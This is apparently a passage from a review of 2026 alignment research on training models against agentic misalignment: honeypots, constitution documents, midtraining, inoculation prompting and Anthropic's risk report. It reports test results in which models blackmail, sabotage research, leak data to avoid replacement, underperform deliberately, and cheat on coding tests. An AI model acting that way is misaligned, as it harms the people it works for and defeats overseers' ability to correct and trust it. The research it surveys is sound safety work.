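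The researchers first tried training on scenarios like those in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of "honeypots", which give an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use the unethical option. The misalignment rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

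Next, the researchers generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant made the same decision as before, but its responses now explained the ethical reasons for it.

| Training data added | Amount | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
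| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user asks the assistant what to do when they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant has no tools and faces no dilemma itself. Training on this data matched the best honeypot result with about 1/28 as much data.

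In a broader automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had used honeypots to train its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on honeypots. Developers who train on the test therefore lose a warning sign while most of the problem remains.

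The honeypot transcripts are ambiguous in much the same way as CoinRun's levels. They fit the rule "respect people's oversight", but also the narrower rule "refuse the obvious temptation in this sort of story". An explanation gives the model evidence about which rule the example illustrates, and advice on many different dilemmas should make the narrower rule a worse fit.

The advice worked mainly because of the quality of the answers, rather than because it was unlike the test. Claude drafted and improved each prompt, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out that final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

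Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents before any fine-tuning on conversations. Some documents discussed the constitution and others were stories about an AI that behaves well, but neither kind targeted blackmail or the other honeypots. A large, well-constructed set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Those stories showed AI characters setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, and described what the characters were thinking. The researchers don't know whether these psychological details matter or whether any stories about a kind AI would work.

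Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they did not just memorise it but acted on it. However, they gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, even after further training on good examples. Some of what they had learned was evidently still knowledge about a character they did not consistently play.

The benefit also persisted through reinforcement learning in a smaller model, where the models that had read the documents stayed ahead of the one that had not. But the reinforcement learning environments were designed to teach harmlessness, so they pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues also do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

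### The same examples with a different lesson

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds training between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage called midtraining. In this stage, the model is trained on synthetic documents that discuss its "model spec", a description of its intended behaviour and the reasons for it. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations follows. The documents are meant to prepare the model to interpret those examples correctly.

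A small experiment about cheese isolates this effect. The fine-tuning data express preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they favour American things, or just because of taste. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

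The copy that had read about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations. This is unusually direct evidence that earlier training can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, although a preference for cheap cheese is far simpler than an intention to respect a user's wishes.

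Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, using two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Their spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation had only one exchange. In the test, the model could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

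| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

These are average rates of misaligned behaviour. Midtraining alone did much worse than the combined training, so the model seems to have needed both the explanation and examples of acting on it.

The advantage of midtraining can disappear with more fine-tuning. Li and colleagues kept the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. But at the upper end of that range, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misalignment with or without midtraining, provided the examples included written reasoning. A harder test would be needed to tell whether midtraining only reduced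 the number of examples needed or the two versions learned different goals.

One experiment compared three versions of a spec. All three had the same five rules, but one added the reasons for each rule, and another added detailed subrules of the same total length as those reasons. Both additions reduced misalignment. Explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5's reasoning did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. A developer who can't list every situation in advance has some reason to prefer explanations, since the reason for a rule may still apply to a new case that none of the subrules cover.

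### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found much less transfer. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, from a set by Tice and colleagues. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries about an AI that faces a choice and behaves well. A second copy was trained on documents in which the AI behaves badly, and a third on neither set. All three then learned to reason about maths, code and factual questions through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

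As expected, the copy trained on documents about good AI behaviour did best on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, and the copy trained on documents about bad AI behaviour did worst, though the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found. The pattern did not hold in more realistic chats. On most of those tests, the two copies trained on extra documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without them. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour.

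The agentic tests measured secret rule-breaking, deliberate underperformance and cheating on coding problems with no honest solution. The three copies did not differ significantly when averaged across these tests. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent, which would explain why even bad examples sometimes helped.

### Do the midtraining results conflict?

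All three studies trained models on synthetic documents, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude, mid-sized and small | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Documents | Claude's constitution, stories about good AI | The model's own spec and its reasons | Fictional AIs choosing well or badly |
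| Later training | General chats, sometimes harmlessness training | Conversations that follow the spec | Reasoning, with no safety training |
| Agentic tests | Blackmail, sabotage, framing someone | Harmful acts to avoid replacement | Covert rule-breaking, impossible coding tasks |
| Effect on those tests | Large | Large | None detected |

The later training is a more likely explanation for the difference than the number of tokens. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone, and Li and colleagues had also found that documents did far less without suitable fine-tuning. The number of tokens is unlikely to be the reason, because OpenAI used about eight times as many as Li and colleagues.

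The results also depend on the choice of tests. In OpenAI's slightly adapted version of the blackmail scenario, which it grouped with the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AI, and both behaved substantially better than the copy with no extra documents. The studies' results are therefore fairly similar on the behaviour they all tested. They differ on covert rule-breaking and cheating, which the Anthropic studies did not test in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect their method to prevent cheating that training rewards.

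The findings therefore do not conflict, but OpenAI's control raises a problem for Anthropic's interpretation. Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on stories about well-behaved AI with models trained on no stories. If training on documents about badly behaved AI also reduces blackmail, part of the improvement they found could come from the documents' subject rather than the values in them. The cheese experiment shows that content can matter, since the two copies learned different values from the same examples. A useful next experiment would train one model on constitutional documents and another on a matching set about a badly behaved AI, give both the same safety training, and then test them for blackmail and cheating.

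Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1-8B on about 3,000 documents that presented concern for animal welfare as part of good decision-making. On new questions about animals, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a copy trained on questions and compassionate answers. The documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the comparison favours them. In a related experiment, documents about animals also made a model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned.

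Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. One possible reason is that these models had already learned to follow instructions before they were trained on the documents. The result still suggests that developers should not assume that a value learned from documents will survive later training. Anthropic's evidence of persistence comes from an easier condition, in which later training also rewarded good behaviour.

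### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a method for training on data that contain behaviour the developers don't want. The developers add an instruction requesting that behaviour during training, then leave it out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs. A model trained on such code might learn to cheat whenever someone asks for a program. If the training prompts ask for code that works only on the supplied tests, the same answers become examples of following instructions.

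The training loss may explain why this works. In an invented example, a model writes test-only code with probability 0.05 when asked for an ordinary program, and 0.9 when asked for test-only code. The loss on a test-only answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it is about 3.0 with the first request and 0.1 with the second. With the second request, the model already does nearly what the training example shows, so there is little loss left to reduce by changing its general behaviour. This fits Wichers and colleagues' further finding that prompts which elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also protect better against it.

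Researchers can use that finding to choose a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes an alternative to prompting. To compare the two methods, it tried ten rewordings of an instruction to be a malicious assistant and kept the one that produced the most misalignment. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues found that adding just one system prompt to the training data reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning.

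The method resembles the experiment in which a security teacher asked for insecure code, and it has a similar weakness. If training links bad behaviour to a request for it, text that resembles the request may bring the behaviour back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study in which statements worded like an inoculation prompt triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite. It also cites evidence that part of the benefit comes from having a fixed prompt during training, whatever its content. The model may associate the behaviour with that prompt without learning that the behaviour was acceptable only because someone had asked for it.

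Anthropic used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to its risk reports. But Wong and colleagues found in 2026 that the method protects only partially when reinforcement learning rewards cheating. One proposed improvement adds clean examples to the training data. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* instead uses an invented word to label the unwanted behaviour, because such a word is less likely to occur in ordinary conversation.

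Inoculation is mainly a defence against faulty feedback, so it does not solve goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense. If raters liked flattery, inoculation could stop a model from learning to flatter everyone, but only if developers noticed the flattery and labelled it. When training rewards going right and getting the coin equally, developers have no bad behaviour to label or request.

### Keeping several goals in play

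The methods described so far try to make a model learn the right goal. Shah and colleagues describe instead keeping every candidate goal that fits the training data and asking a person to decide when the candidates disagree. A CoinRun agent that kept both "get the coin" and "go right" would detect the conflict once the coin was moved and ask which goal to follow, even though nothing in its training had shown which was correct.

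If the intended goal is among the candidates and the agent acts only when all of them favour the same action, every action it takes will fit the intended goal. This guarantee is strong, but it makes the agent very cautious. Suppose an agent keeps the intended goal and ten others, each of which independently favours a different action from the intended goal in 2% of new situations. The agent will have to ask for guidance in 18% of new situations, or in 64% if it keeps fifty others. Most of these questions will be unnecessary, because a single candidate that differs from the rest is enough to stop the agent.

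Giving each candidate goal a weight makes the agent less cautious, because it can ignore implausible goals and ask only when the goals that disagree hold enough weight. But if two goals fit the training data equally well, the data cannot change their relative weights, so the result depends on their starting weights. For example, if the intended goal starts with 3% of the weight and the agent acts whenever goals holding 95% of the weight agree, it can follow a proxy without asking.

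For neural networks, a practical version is to train several models and compare their decisions. In the experiment with boxed answers, one of the five runs still followed requests for another format, so disagreement among the runs could have prompted a question. Comparing runs would not have helped with the smallest model in the option-A experiment, because copies that all follow the same proxy will agree on the wrong answer.

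The approach is harder to apply to language models because running many large models on every request is expensive, and two models seldom write identical text even when they agree. The system would have to compare what their responses would do. Shah and colleagues proposed the approach but did not test it. It may suit an agent that is about to delete files better than one that is drafting a letter, since there are fewer actions to compare and a mistake would do more harm. Training models to ask better questions could reduce the burden on the user, but someone would still have to be available to answer.

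### An outside check on a low-risk claim

Anthropic has applied several of these methods to its released models, so its assessment of those models should give some idea of how much confidence the methods justify. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that the previous rating was "very low".

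Training is only one part of Anthropic's argument. It also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that its assessments would probably have found severe misalignment, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. About training, Anthropic claims only that the processes used for these models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden misalignment affecting their behaviour generally. It combines this with other evidence to conclude that severe misalignment of that kind is very unlikely. The combined argument is convincing only to the extent that its parts would not all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, could weaken both the assessment of current models and the company's experience with earlier ones.

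METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

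The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR states that there were no redactions and that its conclusions did not change. The reviewers did not run their own tests of whether training on advice or constitutional documents transfers, so their doubts do not refute those results, but they do show how far the results are from supporting a claim of safety. A low blackmail rate on an unfamiliar test is evidence that training carried over to that test, but a claim of low risk must also cover situations nobody has tested.

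An argument that relies on models' limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reviews public models' ability to help with AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so it will be harder to tell when the argument no longer holds.
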